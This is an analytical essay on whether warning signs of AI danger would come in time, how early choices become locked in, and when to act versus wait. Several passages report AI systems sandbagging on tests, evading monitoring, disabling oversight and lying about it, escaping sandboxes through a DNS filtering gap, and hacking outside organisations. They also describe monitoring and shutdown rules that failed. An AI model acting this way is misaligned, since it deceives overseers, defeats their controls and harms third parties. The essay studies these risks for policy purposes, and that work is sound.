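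## Whether clear warning would come in time

All these launch rules assume that somebody knows how high the risk is. People who would rather wait before intervening in AI development similarly assume that the danger will become visible first. Waiting works only if the danger becomes visible in time, people recognise it, and they act fast enough. Each of these can fail on its own. An early sign may look like an ordinary software bug, and companies that agree on what a sign means may carry on anyway because a rival would.

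Suppose there is an 80% chance that the danger becomes visible in time, an 80% chance that people then recognise it, and an 80% chance that they then act. Waiting would have only about a 50% chance of working (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). An optimist could fairly argue that the last figure should be higher, because people find it easier to act on a danger they all recognise.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

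In a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argue that warning would come early. They think any path to extinction by a rogue superintelligence passes several "checkpoints", visible developments that would show the risk had become pressing. They begin with the ways one species has wiped out another: competing for its resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment. They argue that superior intelligence isn't the key, since the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

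AI could do none of these things, they argue, until something large and obvious had happened:

- To compete with people for resources, AI would first have to stop depending on them. Machines would have to run the mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and construction sites that keep AI going. Robotics advances much more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.
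- To kill people directly, AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, so governments would first have to build autonomous weapons of that kind.
- To damage the climate seriously, AI would need far more data centres, and people decide whether to build them.

An AI that killed everyone within days of appearing in a laboratory would soon have nobody to run its power stations, and a system capable of long-term planning would presumably take that into account. This is a good argument against the common fear of such a sudden attack, but it assumes that the AI is trying to survive. A cult like Aum Shinrikyo that used AI to design a pathogen would need a laboratory but wouldn't need an automated economy.

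The checkpoints also do more to protect people's lives than to protect their control over the future. An AI that needed human labour for decades could still take over the governments and companies that direct that labour. If permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, the point of no return could come long before AI stopped needing human workers.

A checkpoint is also useful only if people are willing to stop there. Richards and colleagues describe any expansion of AI infrastructure as a checkpoint under human control. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Hardly anyone treats each new data centre as a red flag, because it has an ordinary commercial purpose.

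The essay considers whether an AI could persuade people to build what it needs. It recommends teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies do against phishing emails. These measures make sense against scams, but they are less reassuring now that AI has proved much better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate.

### Small steps and sudden ones

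Another reason to expect warning is that AI may advance in many small steps, as Hanson expects. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) shows why the size of the steps matters. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one should expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the one comes up. If AGI needed a single breakthrough with a 1 in 20 chance each year, an honest forecaster would keep saying "about 20 years" until the breakthrough happened.

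Now suppose AGI needs 20 smaller advances in a row, each taking a year on average. The expected wait is still 20 years at the start, but it falls to five once 15 are complete. The forecast is much more precise, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 years instead of nearly 20. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for hundreds of pages over which picture is right, in chapters such as Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff" and Hanson's "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans".

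Small steps give warning only if people know how many are left. Yudkowsky thinks nobody will know, because each breakthrough leaves people as unsure as before about how many more they need. Another reader added that the steps may be very uneven. If human-level AI requires three abilities and researchers master them one at a time, they will keep improving the first two while they work on the third. The first system with all three will then probably be far beyond human level at two of them. Until that system exists, sceptics can truthfully say that AI lacks something essential. Today's AI is uneven in this way. Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

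The best evidence for gradual progress is that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the same assessment. At that pace, agents would go from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take a working month in about two and a half years. If AI took over much of AI research and the doubling time fell to, say, two months, this would take less than nine months. Bengio and colleagues consider both a dramatic acceleration and a slowdown plausible by 2030. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic warned about models improving themselves and called for a global pause in June 2026.

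Even if AI's abilities grow smoothly, its misbehaviour may not become more visible at the same rate. In some of the experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored worse than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Penalising such behaviour reduces it, but can also teach a model to evade monitoring, so a developer may stop seeing the misbehaviour while its cause remains. The UK AI Security Institute explained in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that test results are harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested.

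### Smoke without an alarm

If early signs do appear, people still have to agree on what they mean. Yudkowsky thinks they won't agree, and he uses a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley to explain why. Students were answering a questionnaire when smoke began to fill the room. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10%. People glanced at one another to see whether this was an emergency, and saw others trying to look calm.

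Yudkowsky expects plenty of evidence that AGI is coming, but no sign that everyone accepts as proof that it is close and that it is time to act. He compares such a sign to a fire alarm. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave the building when they hear one, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too and nobody looks foolish for reacting.

Yudkowsky doubts that clear warning would come in time, partly because even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Outsiders are even worse placed to guess the date, because it depends on what the leading project knows. Researchers also judge the remaining difficulty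 by their current tools, and work at the frontier always feels hard, even as the tools improve. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

People can also explain each milestone away. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier than it looked. At one conference, most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing AI certainly wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One was confident that programs wouldn't score 80% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The best result was then 50–60%, and within months a new paper reported about 70%.

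The historical examples are less conclusive than they seem, because he picked cases in which experts were wrong, and he accepts that many people who said "fifty years" were right. People also sometimes act before experts agree. In August 1939, when many physicists still doubted that an atomic bomb was feasible, Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about the possibility.

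Yudkowsky's argument is also mainly about the arrival of AGI, while someone who waits to act may be looking for evidence of danger. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, from a fire alarm, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 without any such agreement, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But a government can respond to a break-out without knowing when AGI will arrive.

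Yudkowsky's prediction that the heads of major AI research groups would go on dismissing the danger almost until the end has held up poorly. LeCun still dismisses it, but by September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development, so people can now worry in public without looking foolish. People still disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who feels too uncertain to act imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI the same odds as they do and agreed on the right response. If they would then feel comfortable acting, they were held back by worry about other people's opinions, not by the evidence.

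He also doubts that institutions that ignore a danger now will handle it well when a clearer sign comes. In the early days of his institute, people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. But people can learn to respond to warnings. One reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them as children. If-then commitments could do something similar for AI, provided companies and governments practised them.

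### What forecasters expect

In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happened, experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying those chances by the experts' 62% gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

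The experts' median probability for a global catastrophe by 2050 was far lower, at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, so the typical expert expects a smaller disaster without a global one. This is encouraging for people who want to wait, but it doesn't show that a smaller disaster would come first if a global catastrophe did happen. In that case, AI may have advanced too fast for smaller disasters to give useful warning.

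Some harms may also grow without producing an event that shocks people. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A few years of such losses would exceed $100 billion, even if no single incident were large enough to count as a warning event.

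The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would, for safety reasons, restrict a new AI system's first release to the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. These experts therefore think governments are more likely than not to act before the first large disaster. But restricting one release is modest compared with a long halt. Forecasters who expected restrictions to come later argued that companies' own restraint would make government restrictions seem unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release.

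The survey closed on June 10. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because both models had already been released.

### The warnings of 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Agents failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. They couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, a key step in copying themselves. Researchers had seen models disable simulated oversight and then lie about it, but only in laboratory tests, including one where they told a model to reach its goal "at all costs". Bengio and colleagues also found it hard to say how dangerous a model would have to be before governments should require safeguards.

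By autumn, agents had done much more outside the laboratory. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. In July's hacking test, OpenAI's models targeted Hugging Face without being told to, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

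Anthropic's agents hacked three organisations during tests. TechSpot calls this an escape, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says it technically wasn't one, because staff had accidentally given the models internet access. On September 20, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot about a research question.

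None of these incidents was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people could still stop the agents. But they are the kind of warning that people who favour waiting hope for, and the responses came at very different speeds:

| What happened | Response | Time until the response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model gets past its internet restrictions, September 20 | Staff stop the run by hand | Under 3 hours |
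| Same | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Same day |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face, July | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, August 18 | About a month |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australian website, June | Australian authorities hear of it, September | About 3 months |
| OpenAI and Anthropic agents hack other organisations | European Commission plans formal investigations, reported December 4 | About 5 months after the Hugging Face breach |

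The September incident tested rules that OpenAI had announced only a month earlier. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and staff had to pause the run at once if they couldn't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The alert came within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the run went on for another two and a half hours.

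OpenAI resumed on October 1. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, September 28, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. In mid-November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

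Governments have mostly been slower. The American order of June 12 is the main exception, since it came before any disaster. But it restricted who could use two models and left Anthropic free to build better ones. In November, the company announced their successors in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The US government also reviews advanced models under a voluntary framework. When officials briefed companies on it in August, Axios found that it referred to "state of the art" models and "sufficient national risk" without defining either. The Hugging Face breach led to a Senate investigation.

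Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission could open its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year would be very fast for diplomacy, but if the length of tasks AI agents can handle kept doubling every seven months, it would more than triple in that time.

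### Whether the warnings are working

An optimist can point out that the failures so far have been limited and that people noticed and learned from them. This is roughly how Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go wrong. OpenAI stopped its most important work twice in two months, held back a model it could have sold, and replaced a shutdown system that had failed. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has also urged governments to act quickly, before attackers get the hacking abilities that its defenders have now.

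A pessimist can answer that development continued after every warning. The August pause and new rules didn't prevent the September escape, and the September pause lasted only eleven days. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI promised stronger safeguards and had launched the model by September 11.

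Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two months earlier it had called for a global pause. These positions are consistent, because a company can want everyone to pause without being willing to pause alone, but no company will pause if they all reason this way. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies in September, though agreement might be hard to reach. His support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit, TechSpot reports.

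The optimist is right about faults that a company can repair in days or weeks, which companies have a strong interest in fixing because a model that hacks strangers is bad for business. But if a warning showed that alignment methods don't work on more capable systems, solving the problem might take years and would require companies to give up far more. The events of 2026 don't show whether companies would stop for that long, or whether governments would make them, because no warning so far has clearly called for it.

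The public record also contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. In the Australian case, OpenAI took months either to discover what its agent had done or to tell the authorities once it knew. An outside research group, Transluce, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. The department found no evidence that they had affected its systems, and by September 27 OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the agents were its own.

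## Whether early choices become permanent

Even a timely warning is of little use if people can no longer change course. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that societies often end up in that position. While a technology is new, people can steer it fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that "control has become costly and slow".

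Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution and the history of the car, but he also studied tower blocks, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that made such projects hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge used the example of electricity to explain how such systems become entrenched. Planners feared running short of power more than having too much, so they forecast generous growth in demand and built to meet it. Consumers then used more power, which made the forecasts look right and more power stations look necessary.

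In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson argues that the record since then is better than the dilemma suggests. Industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Campaigners for pollution limits often failed at first, but their case grew stronger as the harm increased and engineers showed that cleaner methods worked. New machines also tend to do damage through gases and chemicals that scientists already understand. Parson adds that catching up late counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime, and that kind of collapse is what people who worry about superintelligence fear.

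Parson considers AI one of the hardest technologies to control because the term covers many different activities, and a rule for all of them can easily restrict the wrong ones. He advises acting earlier and on weaker evidence, but with rules that officials can later tighten or loosen. Other critics, whom Genus and Stirling discuss, think Collingridge distinguished too sharply between early and late stages, since developers, regulators and users keep shaping a technology through a long middle period. AI is probably in that period now. How long it lasts depends on what makes AI hard to change, which could be the money invested in it, people who use it to stay in power, or a slow loss of human influence that nobody chooses.

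### Money and machines

Companies building AI data centres reason much as the electricity planners did. In 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

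Money already spent is no reason to continue, because it is gone either way, but a company that leases a data centre still owes rent even if the data centre earns nothing. A halt would therefore hurt landlords, lenders and suppliers as well as AI companies, giving them all reason to oppose it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines these groups and workers whose jobs depend on AI forming a political bloc to defend AI's expansion.

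Stock-market listings add to the pressure. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). If the company announced a long pause, its share price would probably fall within minutes, and outside shareholders and employees would see how much money they had lost. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public good against profit, but they still need investors. It is too early to tell whether the listing will change what the company does.

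The machines are less permanent than the amount spent on them might suggest, because AI chips become outdated within several years and companies have to keep deciding whether to buy more. If training more capable models were banned, investors who had bet on superintelligence would lose a great deal, but much of the equipment would still earn money by running existing models for paying customers. The $3 trillion is therefore a much bigger obstacle to giving up AI than to stopping short of superintelligence.

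Technical standards can persist too. Jedlička describes how Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and how the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one of more than twenty American gauges become the standard. He expects early choices about AI, such as what data to use and which rules to train into a model, to carry over to later models in a similar way. But railways can change gauge if they act together, as those of the American South did in 1886, when they converted about 11,500 miles of track in two days. AI developers train new models far more often than railways replace their track, so a single company can revise such choices fairly cheaply.

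### Regimes that outlast their founders

Political lock-in would be much harder to undo. In Forethought's report *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve an institution or a set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

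Today a ruler who wants a constitution to last forever has to rely on people, who die, change their minds and sometimes rebel. With AGI, the ruler could hand the work to machines:

1. **Preserve the values.** The regime stores an AI that understands the constitution well enough to apply it to cases its founders never imagined. It keeps many copies in different places and corrects errors by majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three goes wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.
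2. **Prevent drift.** The AIs that run the country keep learning, which might change their goals. Whenever a hard case comes up, the regime starts a fresh copy of the original AI and asks for its judgment.
3. **Prevent overthrow.** Loyal machines replace the soldiers and police whose defection has brought down many governments. If the regime also dominates the world, no foreign army can remove it.

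Past attempts at permanent rule have failed, which is a reason to doubt that any regime could achieve it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that foreign powers, ageing leaders, new technologies and rebellions ended earlier regimes, and that AGI could remove all of these causes. An analysis they cite, by Anders Sandberg, suggests that ageing matters less than people might think. It indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. So their case depends mostly on whether a regime could eliminate its rivals and make its machines reliably loyal.

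They are confident that values can be stored and attacks fended off, but somewhat less confident that anyone can align AGI and keep it aligned. If nobody can, they think the likely alternative is rule by misaligned AI, which would be no easier to reverse. They argue that lock-in is feasible but leave open how likely it is. Karnofsky has argued that this century could determine the very long-run future. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls lock-in a weak point in that argument and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

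A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for ten years and uses them to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if each period makes the next one safer. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years. If the risk stays at 10% in each longer period, its chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If the government halves the risk each period, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

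Waiting could therefore mean passing the point of no return well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start such a process. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Two countries could lock in an arrangement by treaty, with each checking that the other's military AIs would obey it. Settlers of other star systems might keep whatever they claimed first if space proved easy to defend.

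These are forecasts about technologies that don't exist, and the figure of a third is one philosopher's judgment. The first ten years are a more practical concern. Leaders have often tried to entrench themselves for that long, and some have succeeded without AI. Limits on who may command AI soldiers or police are easiest to agree on before anyone has such forces.

### A loss of influence that nobody chooses

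*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without a dictator or a rebellious AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over this work, that need shrinks. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and keeps order with machines can more easily ignore its citizens, even if they still vote.

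Competition makes this hard to stop. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions AI could make faster will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back risks falling behind its rivals. The effects can also reinforce one another, as when companies that grow rich from AI gain political influence and use it to loosen the rules on automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people's eventual loss of influence could be effectively irreversible, and count it as an existential catastrophe.

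No single step in this process would justify action. A ministry that lets AI assess benefit claims may well serve people better, and could rehire its staff if the system failed. But after twenty years, few people would know how to do the work, and those who objected might have little power to change anything. Waiting for a warning event would be a poor plan here, because there might never be one.

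Jedlička objects that this scenario includes the feedback that makes things worse but leaves out how people might slow them down through strikes, protest movements and political conflict. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines that threatened their jobs, and farm labourers broke threshing machines for the same reason in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ so much.

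Jedlička is probably right that the process wouldn't be smooth. But the Luddites lost, and he accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so they become less effective as AI replaces workers. His argument is therefore another reason for people who fear gradual disempowerment to act early, while resistance can still succeed. Differences between countries are a more serious problem for the theory, because a country that kept its people economically and militarily necessary could show others that it was possible, provided its rivals didn't overtake it.

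### Rules that stay too long

The same reasoning applies to restrictions. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a government that gains the power to decide which AI models people may publish will probably keep it. AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so officials would have a reason to extend the power each time another appeared. They point out that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped bring about the FBI's surveillance apparatus.

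Nuclear power may be an example of excessive caution that lasted. Parson considers its safety record a remarkable success, but thinks the industry may have built too many precautions, some costly or ineffective, into its equipment and routines. He cites estimates that about 4,000 people exposed to lower levels of radiation from Chernobyl, the worst civilian nuclear accident, will eventually die from that exposure, and that pollution from American coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. If strict rules kept coal plants running by making reactors too expensive, they caused deaths, but nobody can identify the individual victims, so there is little pressure to relax the rules.

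### The first thresholds in AI law

AI laws are already beginning to look dated. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it gives the developer extra duties, such as assessing the risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

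European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. If algorithms have kept improving threefold a year since then, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train at the time would take about 3.7 × 10²³ now. Developers have also found ways to get more out of a model after its main training run. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these are worth another factor of three a year. If both trends held, about 1.4 × 10²² operations would now be enough, roughly a seven-hundredth of the threshold.

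The threshold missed an important model within a year or so. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, rivalled leading American models on many tests but took less than a third of the European figure to train. If the largest training runs have kept growing at their usual rate, they are about 90 times larger after three years. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. The threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer among the most capable, while smaller models with abilities that once seemed alarming fall below it. Raising it would fix the first problem but make the second worse, and lowering it would do the reverse.

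The European Union can correct its threshold more easily than the American states can. The European Commission can change it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months (six if either asks for more time). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't one. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

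Even so, these thresholds are a fairly harmless mistake. A developer they cover unnecessarily has to do paperwork and testing. A threshold that prohibited training, like the one in the draft agreement to halt AI development, would do much more damage if badly set, and rival governments would have to agree on any change.

### How earlier controls ended

The United States has reversed much stricter controls on software. It restricted exports of encryption programs, proposed guaranteeing the government a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action rolled back the restrictions over most of the 1990s, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

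After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who had knowingly aided a crime. This is good evidence that ordinary lawmaking can narrow an excessive proposal, but not that a government will give up a power it already has.

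Some early controls ended because they were meant to be temporary. Parson describes how biologists paused certain gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s while they assessed the danger, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. In 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that could make some dangerous viruses more transmissible, and it lifted the pause in 2017. In AI, President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but a California law used the same threshold later that year.

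The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has lasted since 1970. Any member can leave with three months' notice, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The treaty has held up better than controls on encryption partly because of the interests involved. Encryption controls hurt software companies and banks, which could afford lobbyists and lawyers, and the code spread anyway. Few businesses lost money because other countries lacked the bomb, and the governments that enforced the treaty gained from everyone else's restraint.

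Limits on AI companies look more like the encryption controls. The companies are rich, some of them could argue that model weights are protected speech, and open models cross borders easily, so a strict limit imposed by one country is more likely to erode than to last. A limit might last longer if it gives governments powers that are useful for other purposes, such as surveillance, or if it is part of a treaty between rivals who each fear what the other would do without it. A handful of cases, most of them American, can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason to ask who would gain from keeping a restriction as well as who would lose.

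### What people could undo

The main choices differ both in who can reverse them and in what would remain afterwards:

| Choice | What reversal takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on reporting | A president's signature | Very little |
| Testing and reporting duties in law | Repeal or an expiry date | Compliance costs already paid |
| European training threshold | A Commission act that survives objections | Very little |
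| Pause in funding one kind of research | A decision by the funding agency | Lost research time |
| Licences for publishing models | Repeal, or a successful court challenge | Projects that people abandoned |
| International halt | Agreement between rival governments | Lost benefits and new powers of inspection |
| Dependence on AI in government or the army | People with the skills and authority to take over | Years of rebuilding |
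| Release of open model weights | Nobody can reverse it | Every copy |
| Launch of a superintelligence that resists control | People can't reverse it | Its power over them |

Resilience measures hardly belong in the table, since offline backups and screening of DNA orders stay useful however AI develops. The other measures can be easier to reverse in law than in practice. Reporting duties, for example, are easy to repeal but might survive for decades because nobody cares enough to remove them, though this matters little if they are easy to comply with.

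Lawmakers can make a restriction easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win support for renewing it. An expiry date doesn't guarantee reversal, however. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Lawmakers can also let a regulator adjust technical limits without a new statute, though this gives unelected officials more power.

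## How to weigh acting now against waiting to learn

A rule that lawmakers can easily repeal lets them act now and correct any mistake later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until people know more "option value". In papers published in 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain, and Claude Henry asked the same about irreversible investments in general. They found that someone who expects to learn more should lean towards the choice they can undo, even if they don't mind taking risks. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

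Suppose a company is considering draining a marsh that may protect a town from floods. Draining it is equally likely to bring a gain of $10 million or a loss of $6 million, so the expected gain from draining now is $2 million. But if a year's study would show whether the marsh protects the town, and the delay would reduce the gain from draining by $1 million, the company should wait. It would then have an equal chance of draining the marsh and gaining $9 million or leaving it alone and gaining nothing, for an average of $4.5 million. The advantage of waiting disappears if the company would learn nothing from the study, or if it could cheaply refill the marsh.

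In AI policy, the argument for delaying steps that are hard to undo can support either side. Nobody could undo the launch of a superintelligence that resisted control, which is a reason to delay the launch. Strict rules may also be hard to undo, especially if rival governments have to agree to loosen them, which is a reason to delay the rules. Climate policy has a similar problem, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and money spent on replacing a power station can't be recovered.

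The marsh also stays as it is while the company studies it, but AI development continues while governments decide whether to intervene. Getting the same protection would require halting development during the study, which is one of the interventions in dispute. So waiting doesn't necessarily keep options open.

Extinction is more permanent than any law, so the irreversibility effect favours caution about launching a superintelligence. How much caution is warranted depends on how likely the catastrophe is, what people would give up by being cautious and whether they would learn anything in time by waiting.

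### An illustration with invented numbers

In this example, the danger is real with probability p, and a catastrophe would cost L. Action costs c whenever people take it. Acting early prevents a share e₁ of the expected loss, and acting late prevents a share e₂. People who wait get a usable warning with probability q if the danger is real, and they act only then. The expected costs are:

- Act now: c + p × (1 − e₁) × L
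- Wait: p × [q × (c + (1 − e₂) × L) + (1 − q) × L]

Acting now is therefore better when

c < p × [L × (e₁ − q × e₂) + q × c].

With L = 100, c = 2 and e₁ = e₂ = 0.5, action halves the loss whether it comes early or late. If p is 10% and the chance of a usable warning, q, is 50%, the expected loss, including c, is 7 for acting now and 7.6 for waiting. If q rises to 70%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 6.6. The two options are equal when q is about 63%.

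| Setting | Act now if the chance of a usable warning is below | Whose position it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| p = 95% | Almost 100% | Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect disaster |
| p = 10% | 63% | Bengio, who takes the risk seriously and doubts there will be time |
| p = 5% | 21% | Someone who shares the median AI researcher's estimate |
| p = 1% | Never | A sceptic such as LeCun, though he rejects precise estimates |
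| p = 10%, but e₁ = 0.3 and e₂ = 0.6 | 17% | Hanson, who expects later work to be better aimed |
| p = 1%, but c = 0.1 and e₁ = e₂ = 0.2 | 50% | MacAskill and Moorhouse on cheap preparation |

(The first four rows use the basic values for everything except p.)

The people named might not accept these numbers, but the table shows which beliefs most affect the choice between acting now and waiting. Someone who thinks later action would be twice as effective as early action can put the risk at 10% and still wait, unless warnings are very unlikely. The last row shows why the cheaper proposals in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* can appeal to people who think the danger is remote. Those measures prevent less of the loss but cost a twentieth as much.

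If there is an 80% chance that a warning comes in time, an 80% chance that people then recognise it and an 80% chance that they then act on it, the chance of all three, q, is about 51%. Acting now is then better if the risk is 10%, and waiting is better if it is 5%. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite decisions because of a fairly small disagreement about the risk.

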